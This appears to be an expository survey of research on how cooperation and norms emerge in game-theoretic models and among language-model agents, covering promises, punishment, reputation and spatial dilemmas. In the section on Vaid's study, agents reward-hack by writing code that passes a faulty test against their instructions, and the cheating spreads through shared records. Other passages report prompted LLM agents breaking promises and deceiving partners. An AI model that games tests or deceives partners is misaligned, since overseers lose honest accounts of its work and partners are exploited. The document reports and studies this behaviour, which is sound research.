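A neutral agent makes 98.9 per cent of its promises sincerely, but a tenth of those go wrong. The other 1.1 per cent are insincere, and nine-tenths of those end in defection. Mistakes therefore account for 9.9 per cent of all promises, and betrayals for 1 per cent. So a partner can safely forgive a broken promise once it has learned that the agent is honest, and can stop listening after a string of broken promises. With messages, the neutral agents' play changed accordingly, from most resembling harsh versions of tit-for-tat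 to resembling forgiving ones.

As far as the published prompts show, the agents could not confess to a mistake, because an agent's prompt lists the past moves as the program carried them out and does not mark the errors. An agent can state its intention and let its partner compare that with the move, or it can propose a fresh start, as in the sample game. The experiment did not compare these two kinds of message, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from agents distinguishing mistakes from betrayals.

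Tirapongprasert and colleagues also examined the model's internal activations. Of the deceptive agents' 1,261 defections after a promise, 25 were errors and the rest were deliberate betrayals. The activations separated the two groups perfectly, although the model's written reasoning did not distinguish them. The activations came from the point at which the agent was stating its move, when the network presumably already represents the word it is about to write, so the perfect separation is less remarkable than it may seem.

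### Which character would spread

Tirapongprasert and colleagues put the average payoffs into the replicator dynamics, the equation that Puelma Touzel used for norms, to see how a population of such agents might evolve. They repeated the calculation on 2,000 resampled versions of their data. Without messages, a population of neutral agents was stable in 86 per cent of these and a population of deceivers in 26 per cent. With messages, the deceivers died out, and a benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent.

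The benevolent population does not cooperate very much, however. With a 10 per cent error rate, two agents that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 points a round, and two that always tried to defect would average 1.29. Tirapongprasert and colleagues print payoffs that fit the version with messages, and in these two benevolent agents average only 1.90 and two neutral agents 2.33. When a benevolent agent meets a neutral one, the benevolent agent gets 2.34 and the neutral agent 1.84.

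These four payoffs are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma where benevolence is the defection. A benevolent agent does slightly better than a neutral one against either type, but a population of benevolent agents earns less than a population of neutral ones. This may be because the benevolent agents were instructed to defend their score, since their play came closest to a form of tit-for-tat that keeps retaliating for several rounds. The advantage that lets them invade a neutral population is one hundredth of a point, so another batch of games could easily reverse it.

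### When the victim cannot withdraw

Messages had the opposite effect on deceivers in a four-player game. In each round, every agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. The harvesters shared the available apples and the cleaners got nothing. Eight units of waste arrived per round and each cleaner removed four, so the group needed two cleaners a round on average. If too much waste piled up, the apples stopped growing.

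One deceptive agent joined three honest ones. The table shows the average payoff per round.

| The deceiver's companions | Deceiver, silent | Deceiver, with messages | Each companion, silent | Each companion, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three benevolent agents | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Three neutral agents | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |

The companions cleaned in 71 to 78 per cent of rounds when they could talk, compared with about 62 per cent when they could not. The group as a whole produced more, but the deceiver's gain was larger than the group's, so its companions together ended up with less. The deceiver had pledged to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested.

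Every agent could see what the others had done, so its lies were visible. But an agent that stops cleaning in this game harms the two honest agents as well as the liar, whereas a victim in the Prisoner's Dilemma can stop cooperating with the liar without harming anyone else. Tirapongprasert and colleagues add that the messages went to the whole group, so no single agent had to call out the liar. The two games also differ in their payoffs and number of players, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

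Communication can also lower payoffs among honest agents. In groups that mixed neutral and benevolent agents, total payoffs fell slightly when the agents could send messages, because they cleaned too much and left apples unpicked.

Earlier work on shared resources had shown more of the benefits of communication. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, so agents who start with a full lake can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other scenarios, with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, work the same way.

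Most models of the time exhausted the resource almost at once. The best, GPT-4o, preserved it for the full 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Piatti and colleagues then removed the discussions for the four models that had done at all well, and overuse rose by 22 per cent. They classified 54 per cent of utterances as negotiation and only 1 per cent as excuses or punishment. In another test, a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, and the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

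Researchers still build on GovSim, for example in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), but the 2024 survival rates come from models that are long out of date.

### Does it matter what the message says?

Removing messages also removes text from the prompt, and language models can react to text regardless of its content. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* includes a check for this. Nunzio Lorè and colleagues had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, the Stag Hunt and Harmony, a game in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does. Each game lasted ten rounds and used one of six cover stories.

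When each agent could send a message before every round, the agents mostly stopped alternating between moves. The share of moves that differed from the agent's previous one fell from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent. Mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

Some of the drop in switching probably has little to do with trust. In Harmony, where players don't need promises from each other, switching fell by 43.5 points, almost as much as in the Prisoner's Dilemma (45.8). Lorè and colleagues also replayed individual decisions with different text in place of the partner's message. For Qwen 2.5, the real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points, and an irrelevant text lowered it by 7.4. For Granite 3.3, the latest message made no detectable difference, although messages had cut its switching by 73.5 points over whole games.

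The agents also did not take messages entirely at face value. For Gemma 2 and Granite, which kind of message made play steadier, selfish or cooperative, depended on what the partner had just done. Messages increased switching in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and cover story. All five had cover stories about social life or teamwork.

Communication has had its clearest effect in the Stag Hunt, where in theory it is most likely to help. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports that a minimal communication channel raised cooperation in this game from 0 to 96.7 per cent. Two larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

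### Promises that carry no weight

In the first of two studies of broken promises, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers assigned the promises themselves. They told each of nine models that it had publicly announced a certain move, told it what the other players had announced, and asked what it would do. The games were one-shot, with three to five players. Averaged over six games, the models broke their assigned promises 56.6 per cent of the time.

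This figure should be compared with the rate for a model that ignored its own promises. The experiment covered every possible promise equally, so such a model would break half of its promises in a game with two options and five-sixths in a game with six. With three games of each kind, that averages 66.7 per cent, which is exactly the rate for GPT-5-mini. A high rate here may therefore mean only that the promise had no influence on the choice. This fits another finding, that in most cases the models' written reasoning showed little or no awareness that they were breaking a promise.

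The Diner's Dilemma is the closest of the six games to the Prisoner's Dilemma. A group splits a restaurant bill equally, and each diner orders a cheap dish (worth 5, price 2) or an expensive one (worth 10, price 8). With five diners, someone who switches to the expensive dish gains 5 in value and adds only 6/5 = 1.2 to their share of the bill. But if everyone orders the expensive dish, each diner ends up with 2 points, compared with 3 if everyone orders the cheap one.

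GPT-5 and its two smaller versions always ordered the expensive dish, whatever they had supposedly promised. Llama 3.3 70B almost always ordered the cheap one. They broke promises at similar rates in this game, but the GPT models did so by exploiting the group, while Llama mostly did so by being more generous than it had promised. Promises did influence some models. Qwen3 30B, for example, kept every promise in a game about contributing to a common fund.

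In the second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents made their own promises. In each of ten rounds, groups of five agents planned privately, announced a move and then chose one. GPT-5.2 broke 97 per cent of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma but 15 per cent in a coordination game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke a promise in the coordination game but broke 62 per cent in a game where somebody had to volunteer for an unpleasant job.

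Mixed groups had a further problem because Llama 4 Maverick tended to act on what others announced, while GPT-5.2 and Claude did not. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, they learned to be honest. In the first round, most of them announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Their ratings of each other's reliability rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they cooperated no more than before, and their payoffs stayed at 2 points throughout.

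### Borrowed norms

If agents can send messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an experimenter can compare what they say with what they do, and see how they recover from a defection. In the game Taiji and Ikegami used, the experimenter sees only moves, so the version with messages is better for studying trust and how agents repair it.

Gemma's neutral agents had instructions to think about their long-run interest but none to be honest, yet they broke only 1.1 per cent of their promises to cooperate. This does not show that the norm of keeping one's word emerged in the experiment. Nothing in the experiment changed the model's weights, so the habit must have come from its training, as language models' knowledge of tit-for-tat does. The deceptive and benevolent characters came from the prompt. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest letting such characters emerge through selection as a next step.

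In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar habit in a board game of conquest where players can make non-binding deals. Language models kept 70.2 per cent of their agreements and people 65.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a few words to the prompt telling the models to deceive when necessary made them less reliable and raised their win rate from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent, so their usual reliability had been losing them games.

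The results for small models may not carry over to larger ones. The finding about repair comes only from Gemma 3 12B, and Lorè and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The honesty of the neutral Gemma agents looks especially hard to generalise, because GPT-5.2 broke nearly all its promises in the Diner's Dilemma. But the two experiments used different games, group sizes and prompts, and the GPT-5.2 agents had to plan their announcement and their move separately, which may have encouraged them to consider lying. The benefit of talk in the Stag Hunt has more support, since it appeared in both small and larger models. None of these experiments included GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

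An experiment on how a norm of promising emerges would have to start without that norm. Researchers could give a population of agents a meaningless invented word and let pairs exchange it before they play. If a norm developed, agents would come to treat defecting after saying the word as worse than defecting without saying it, even when the defector was a stranger. Some populations should also end up ignoring the word. If every population treated it as a promise from the first round, the agents would probably be applying a norm they already had.

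## Third parties who punish, remember and report

When two players meet alone, only the victim can respond to a defection. Robert Axelrod, who ran the tit-for-tat tournaments, added bystanders in a simulation he published in 1986. He defined a norm as existing to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen acting differently. This definition is looser than Bicchieri's because it leaves out expectations, but it makes norms easy to measure in a simulation.

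### Axelrod's norms game

The norms game has the same conflict as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but with 20 players. Each player in turn gets a chance to defect. A defector gains 3 points and each of the other 19 players loses 1, while cooperating changes nobody's score. If everyone defects, each player ends the round with 3 − 19 = −16 points, compared with 0 if nobody defects.

Each chance to defect comes with a known probability S, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given player will see it. A player who sees a defection can punish it, which costs the punisher 2 points and the defector 9. Two inherited numbers between 0 and 1 determine what a player does:

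- **Boldness** is the risk the player will take. It defects whenever S is lower than its boldness.
- **Vengefulness** is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen.

After four rounds, a new generation replaces the old one. Players whose scores are at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations then change some of the copies.

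Suppose one player always defects, one always punishes, and the other 18 do neither. The punisher will see two of the four defections on average.

| | From the defections | From the punishments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The defector | +12 | −18 | −6 |
| The punisher | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Each of the other 18 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The punisher scores lowest, and the players who leave punishment to it score highest. This is second-order free-riding. Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain that people who punish defectors provide a public good, and that cooperators who never punish can exploit them.

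Selection therefore reduces vengefulness, and once vengefulness is low, bolder agents score higher. The collapse is hard to reverse because a lone punisher among 19 constant defectors would see about 38 defections in a generation and lose 76 points by punishing them, while each defector would lose only 18 from being punished.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations each and got three different outcomes, but he concluded that the norm should usually collapse. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for a million generations each. The norm collapsed almost every time, confirming his conclusion.

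### Punishing those who do not punish

Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. If a player sees a defection and ignores it, each of the 18 others notices with probability S, as before. Any who notice can give up 2 points to make that player lose 9.

If everyone is fully vengeful, a player who ignores a defection saves 2 points and loses 18 × S × 9 = 162S on average. Ignoring it gains the player points overall only if S is below about 1.2 per cent. In all five of Axelrod's runs with the metanorm, the players became vengeful and stopped defecting.

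Punishing non-punishers is also costly, so the metanorm seems to face the same problem as the norm it supports. Axelrod avoided this by using one number, vengefulness, to control both kinds of punishment. A player therefore cannot punish defectors while leaving the non-punishers to others. Galan and Izquierdo doubt that the norm could last if the two kinds of punishment were not linked.

In their simulations with the link, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but it had still usually collapsed after a million. When boldness is zero, nobody defects, so vengeful and forgiving players get the same score. Vengefulness can then drift downwards by chance, much as unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of tit-for-tat players. This drift is not visible in the players' behaviour until a bold mutant appears and nobody punishes it.

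Galan and Izquierdo also changed the settings one at a time:

| Change to the metanorms game | Result |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent | The norm collapses much sooner |
| Punishing a non-punisher costs 0.2 and takes away 0.9, instead of 2 and 9 | The norm collapses quickly and stays that way |
| Parents chosen by comparing two random players at a time | The norm collapses quickly and almost always |
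| Temptation of 10 instead of 3 | The norm survives in almost all runs |

They consider the smaller fines more realistic, because people may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting but rarely at colleagues who don't complain about it. With Axelrod's numbers, a player can gain at most 3 points a round by defecting but can lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish.

Surprisingly, the higher temptation keeps vengefulness high. Selection depends on how a player scores relative to the others. If everyone is fully vengeful, a defector gains 3 points and each of the others loses 1, which puts the defector 4 points ahead. Punishment then takes 171S from the defector, while each of the others loses 2S on average by punishing, so defecting improves a player's relative score when S is below 4/169, or 2.4 per cent. Raising the temptation to 10 moves this limit to 11/169, or 6.5 per cent. Players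 then defect more often and more visibly, which makes it riskier to ignore a defection and so sustains vengefulness. A norm that people are often tempted to break may therefore be easier to enforce, at least in this model.

Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, found that much of the collapse depended on how the program handled ties. When nobody defects, every score and the standard deviation are 0, so every player counts as one standard deviation above the average. Galan and Izquierdo's program therefore copied everyone twice and deleted half the copies at random, which made vengefulness fluctuate a lot. Mahmoud and colleagues changed only this case, giving each player one copy. The norm then collapsed in 12.8 per cent of 1,000 runs, down from nearly 70 per cent.

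The effect of mutation was also less simple than it had seemed. In batches of ten runs, collapse was most common at a mutation rate of about 0.5 per cent, occurring in 80 per cent of runs, and never occurred at 0.01 per cent.

Metanorms can hold a norm in place for a long time, but the model gives no reliable estimate of how long. The estimate changes from 70 to 13 per cent depending on how ties are handled, so we can learn little from it about human societies or other learning agents.

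### Punishment can support a bad rule

The calculation of 162S does not depend on what the rule requires. Suppose the players in Axelrod's game had a rule that everyone must throw away 3 points each round. If the others were fully vengeful, a player who refused would save 3 points but lose 171S on average, and so would come out ahead only if S was below about 1.8 per cent. The metanorm would protect this rule just as it protects the rule against defecting, although this rule makes everyone worse off.

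Boyd and Richerson (1992) argue in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that punishment can sustain behaviours other than cooperation. Punishment can explain why a rule persists once a group has it, but it doesn't explain why the group has that rule or show whether the rule does any good. Punishment by bystanders is therefore evidence of a norm, but not of a cooperative one. High payoffs are also a poor test for norms, since a population that wastes 3 points a round might have a very strong one.

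### Strangers who pass defection on

The norms game gives players an additional move, punishment, but a community can enforce cooperation without such a move. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) proved that people who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even if each knows only what has happened to them personally.

*Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) describes a strategy for players who cannot recognise each other or see other pairs' moves. In every round, the players form random pairs and play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player cooperates until it meets a defection, and from then on it defects against everyone. A defection therefore spreads from player to player and eventually reaches the one who started it.

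With four players and the customary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the process is short enough to follow:

1. A player defects on an innocent partner and gets 5. The other two cooperate with each other.
2. In the next round, the defector has a two-in-three chance of meeting another innocent player and getting 5 again. Its first victim then meets the last innocent player and defects, so everyone is now infected.
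3. Otherwise, the defector meets its first victim. Both defect and get 1 each, and step 2 repeats.
4. Once everyone is infected, everyone gets 1 in every round.

Never defecting is the better choice if the probability of another round, δ, is at least 0.69. For two fixed partners who use the same threat, the threshold is only 0.50. Punishment takes longer in a larger community because the number of infected players can at most double each round, so it takes at least five rounds to reach all 20 members.

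The threat also has to be credible. In a large community, a player who has just met the first defection may do better to keep cooperating, because defecting would spread the infection faster. Kandori's answer requires the loss from being exploited to be large enough that an infected player does not want to risk cooperating. Pei points out that this loss has to become implausibly large as the community grows, and that a single mistake is enough to destroy all cooperation.

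Glenn Ellison fixed both weaknesses in 1994 by adding amnesties. After each round, all players see the same random number and return to cooperation if it is high enough. Since an amnesty may stop the spread of defection anyway, victims gain less by slowing it down and become willing to defect. Cooperation is then possible for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs if players are patient enough, and it survives rare mistakes. Ellison also showed that very patient players can sustain cooperation without the random number.

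The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma help here, because an infected player punishes by defecting, which is what it would want to do in a single round anyway. In a market where buyers decide whether to trust sellers they don't know, a buyer who has been cheated once gains nothing by refusing to trust the next seller, who is probably honest, so the infection stops there. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found a way to sustain cooperation in such games, but it is far more elaborate and delays the punishment until the infection has had time to spread.

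The contagion strategy is a rule that a whole population shares, and the original defector does suffer defections from players it never harmed. But it is hard to call this a sanction, because the players cannot tell who broke the rule and mostly punish people who did nothing wrong. Such misdirected punishment does less damage when little is at stake, and *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement*, which presents a later model that allows for mistakes, associates community enforcement with low-stakes ties such as networks for advice and job recommendations.

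### Reputation and justified refusal

Players can target punishment much better if they know something about each other. Kandori's second result is that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically.

Researchers usually study this with the donor game, in which one player, the donor, can give up c points so that another receives b points, with b larger than c. Gintis's chain of helpers is a donor game with c = 1 and b = 3. If two players each act as donor to the other, they play a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. In the donor game, though, the recipient never gets to return the favour, so any reward has to come from someone else. This is why biologists call the mechanism indirect reciprocity.

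The simplest way to keep track of reputations is an image score, which rises when a player helps and falls when it refuses. Players help anyone whose score is high enough. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, summarise theoretical work showing that this rule can keep out players who never help if q × b > c, where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score. With b = 3 and c = 1, donors must know the score more than a third of the time.

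But image scoring discourages players from punishing those who refuse to help. Suppose Ann refuses to help Ben, who has a good reputation, and Carl later has the chance to help Ann. Under the rule, Carl should refuse, but refusing would lower his own score. He would save 1 point now but might miss out on 3 later when he needs help himself, so he does better to help her. Players who help everybody are second-order free riders, because they leave it to others to refuse people like Ann. They can spread by drift, and players who never help can then return.

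The solution is to judge a refusal by who was refused. One such rule, which theorists call stern judging, works like this:

| | Recipient has a good reputation | Recipient has a bad reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor helps** | donor becomes good | donor becomes bad |
| **Donor refuses** | donor becomes bad | donor becomes good |

Ann's refusal to help Ben gives her a bad reputation. Carl can then justifiably refuse to help Ann, which saves him a point and preserves his good reputation. If he helped her, he would lose that reputation and probably the next donation too. The rule therefore needs no separate punishment for second-order free riders. Ann can regain a good reputation by helping someone who has one.

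Vallinder and Hughes report that eight rules of this general type can keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad. A complete rule needs eight judgements, because the donor and the recipient can each be good or bad, and the donor can help or refuse. The eight stable rules agree on five of these judgements, including that a good donor who refuses a bad recipient remains good. The other three can go either way, which gives 2³ = 8 rules, and a community needs only one of them.

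A rule for judging reputations also comes closer to Bicchieri's normative expectations than anything in the two-player game. Carl's and Ann's refusals are the same move with the same immediate payoffs, but others approve of only one of them, and this affects what each player should do. In these models, though, the theorist writes the rule and then checks whether it is stable.

Contagion and reputation change only who meets whom and what the players know about each other, not the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the donor game. The payoffs alone therefore don't explain why no norms emerged in Taiji and Ikegami's simulation, where the players had nobody else to meet.

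The main difficulty is that people can judge Carl's refusal only if they know that he refused, whom he refused and what reputation she had. This is harder to learn in large or loosely connected populations. People also don't always have a reason to report truthfully, so gossip, like other cheap talk, can be unreliable.

Agents that learn purely by reinforcement would face the same deadlock with reputations as with signals, because a good reputation is worth earning only if donors already take it into account. Language models at least start with a concept of reputation.

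### Language models in the donor game

Vallinder and Hughes left the rule for judging reputations to the agents. Each population consisted of 12 copies of the same language model, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents formed pairs, and one agent in each pair could donate any amount to the other, who received twice that amount. No pair met again, and the agents did not know how many rounds there would be.

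Before deciding, a donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given away when it was last a donor. It also saw what the agent that received that donation had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. This is about the least information an agent would need to recognise a justified refusal.

Each agent wrote down a strategy before the game began. The richer half of the population survived into the next generation, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Each model had five runs of ten generations. Average resources would stay at 10 units if nobody ever gave anything and would reach 30,720 if everyone always gave away everything.

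Of the three models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became clearly more cooperative over the generations. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved a little, with several runs rising before a crash, and GPT-4o became less generous. Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. The average first-generation donation was 50, 53 and 54 per cent in those three, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot develop if initial generosity is below some threshold, though five runs are limited evidence for this.

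In another version of the experiment, donors could also give up some of their resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini's agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude's average resources rose, but its agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, a handful of times in several thousand. So few punishments can hardly explain the improvement. The threat of punishment might, but so might luck, because Claude's results varied a lot between runs.

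Cooperation was weaker when donors could see only the recipient's last donation, so seeing earlier donations too helped in some way. But a sample strategy from Claude's tenth generation does the opposite of a rule of justified refusal, which would favour a recipient who gave little to a stingy partner over one who gave little to a generous partner. The donor gives away a share of its resources equal to 76 per cent of the recipient's last donation, plus 19 per cent of the donation before that in the chain, 5 per cent of the one before that, and a fixed 19 percentage points. Two recipients might each have given away 30 per cent, the first to a partner who had given 90 per cent and the second to a partner who had given 10 per cent. If the third donation in the chain was 50 per cent in both cases, the first recipient gets 61 per cent of the donor's resources and the second gets 46 per cent.

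This strategy treats nearby generosity as a good sign, which may be enough to support cooperation but does not involve judging whether a refusal was right. The populations still show some features of a norm. Newcomers learned from survivors and applied what they learned to strangers, and outcomes differed between runs. As with other language models, it is unclear how much of this behavior came from their training text. The three models date from 2024, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest.

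### A record that spreads cheating

Reputation systems depend on a record of what others have done. Among language models that work together, such a record can also spread bad behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents were not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and one agent's cheating did not harm the others.

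Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests for its code was faulty and failed every correct solution. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task could not be completed. Cheating meant writing code that passed the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a file with their teammates' earlier code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

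Among agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model that Vaid used in most of the experiments, 7 per cent cheated when working alone. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

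An accepted cheat could have this effect by showing agents how to cheat or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Vaid separated the two by showing agents the same code with different labels. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. So the label mattered, but rejecting a cheat gave little protection once others could read it. In Axelrod's game, by contrast, a player that sees a punished defection learns nothing new about how to defect.

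The labels do not cleanly test normative expectations, because an agent can also learn from "accepted" that the cheat works. Messages from teammates are better evidence. When the record had no labels, 54 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, but only 18 of 84 did if an honest teammate had also posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. The warning did not change the task or the reward, although it may have worked partly by reminding agents of their instructions. It was much less effective after the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 per cent of agents still cheated in that case.

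Vaid also placed one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. After three rounds, 30 per cent of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, and 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

Boyd and Richerson warned that punishment can support a bad practice, and evidently approval can too. It is less clear whether the agents acquired a norm of cheating. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.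 The practice seems to have depended on what the agents could see at the time, whereas soldiers in the trenches could pass on the rules of a truce to men who had not seen it begin.

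## Games with space, time and many actions

In the games described so far, an agent can cooperate, defect or punish just by choosing to. In a simulated world, it must first learn how to carry out these choices. It moves around a map, sees only what is nearby, and starts out not knowing what its actions do. Researchers use such worlds to study sequential social dilemmas, in which private and common interests conflict.

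These worlds allow solutions that a two-move game cannot represent. Koster and colleagues, who object to fixing every payoff in advance, describe agents that learned to take turns cleaning a river. The agents could have held separate territories instead, but they converged on the same solution as human players.

More freedom also makes actions harder to interpret. An agent that fires at another may be punishing it or just removing a competitor.

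### Cooperation as a skill

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced these dilemmas with two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and every apple grows back after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal, and they earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it.

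In both games, cooperation and defection are properties of a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it sees. No single move means "defect". In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues measured how often an agent fired its beam. Agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

The researchers then worked out which dilemma the agents were facing:

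1. They trained some agents where apples were plentiful and hits had little effect, and treated the resulting peaceful policies as cooperation.
2. They trained others where apples were scarce and hits removed a rival for a long time, and treated the resulting aggressive policies as defection.
3. They paired the policies in every combination, let them play whole episodes, and averaged the scores.

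This gives a two-by-two table. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | B is peaceful | B is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is peaceful** | 30, 30 | 5, 40 |
| **A is aggressive** | 40, 5 | 10, 10 |

Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both give players a reason to defect. A Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and a Stag Hunt has only fear. The invented table is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and so were most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering. In that game, two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack produced all three kinds of dilemma, depending on the settings.

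The payoff table leaves out how hard each policy is to learn. When Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples peacefully, whereas in Wolfpack, hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. The same change in the learners can therefore have opposite effects in two games with the same payoff table.

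Patience makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in both of Leibo's games, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of defecting is also delayed. An agent first spends time aiming at its rival, then collects extra apples once the rival is gone.

The method depends on which behaviour the researchers count as cooperation and where they set the cut-offs. A policy that falls between the cut-offs is neither cooperative nor defecting.

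Leibo's agents have nothing like a norm. There are only two of them, too few to form a population or to include a bystander who could object to an attack, and how often they attack depends largely on the supply of apples. Each agent also treats the other as part of the environment, so its behavior doesn't depend on expectations about what others approve of.

### Practising on a silly rule

Some rules help people who do not know why they work. In parts of Latin America, cooks add a handful of ash when they prepare maize. Most can explain it only as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents a disease called pellagra. Other food rules appear to have no such benefit, and people who follow both kinds often cannot tell them apart.

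In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020, extended version 2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether useless rules might help a group learn useful ones. In their simulated world, eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, look for berries for 1,000 steps. Berries come in 24 colours, are worth 4 points each, and are so plentiful that agents hardly compete for them. One colour is poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent eats it, that agent gets only 1 point per berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one did the damage.

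Agents can fire a punishing beam at each other. In some versions of the world, an agent that eats a forbidden berry becomes marked, which means that it changes colour in the eyes of the others. It cannot see its own mark, which disappears when someone punishes it. The mark changes what the beam is worth:

| Target | Points for the punisher | Points for the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
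| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The experiment compared three conditions. With no rule, no agent was marked. With the important rule, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent. With the silly rule, eating either the poisonous berry or one particular harmless berry marked an agent.

The agents learned to avoid the poison with either set of rules, but never without one. In both cases, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer forbidden berries. After the initial learning, both groups with rules earned more than the group without, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment.

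The silly rule also raised earnings, but only for a time. Koster and colleagues divided training into ten periods. In the fourth, fifth and sixth, populations with both rules earned more than populations with only the important rule, though the difference in the sixth is not statistically significant after correcting for testing ten periods. Late in training, populations with two kinds of forbidden berry also ate fewer forbidden berries in total than populations with one.

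Koster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whatever the agent has eaten, so practice on one rule carries over to another. Obeying is specific to each rule, because learning to avoid pink berries does not teach an agent to avoid teal ones. The silly rule creates more offenders early on, which gives the agents more practice at punishing. Once punishment is quick and reliable, an agent that eats poison soon loses 35 points and can connect the loss with the berry.

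To test this explanation, they switched off learning and placed agents one at a time in a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Agents from the silly-rule condition punished the marked agent more readily and were better at avoiding the poison. Since only the rules differed between conditions, this is good evidence that the extra rule improved both skills.

The evidence that one skill led to the other is weaker. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that did more punishing early in training spent less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). Among the 15 that also had the silly rule, the relationship was weaker and could be due to chance (r = −0.39).

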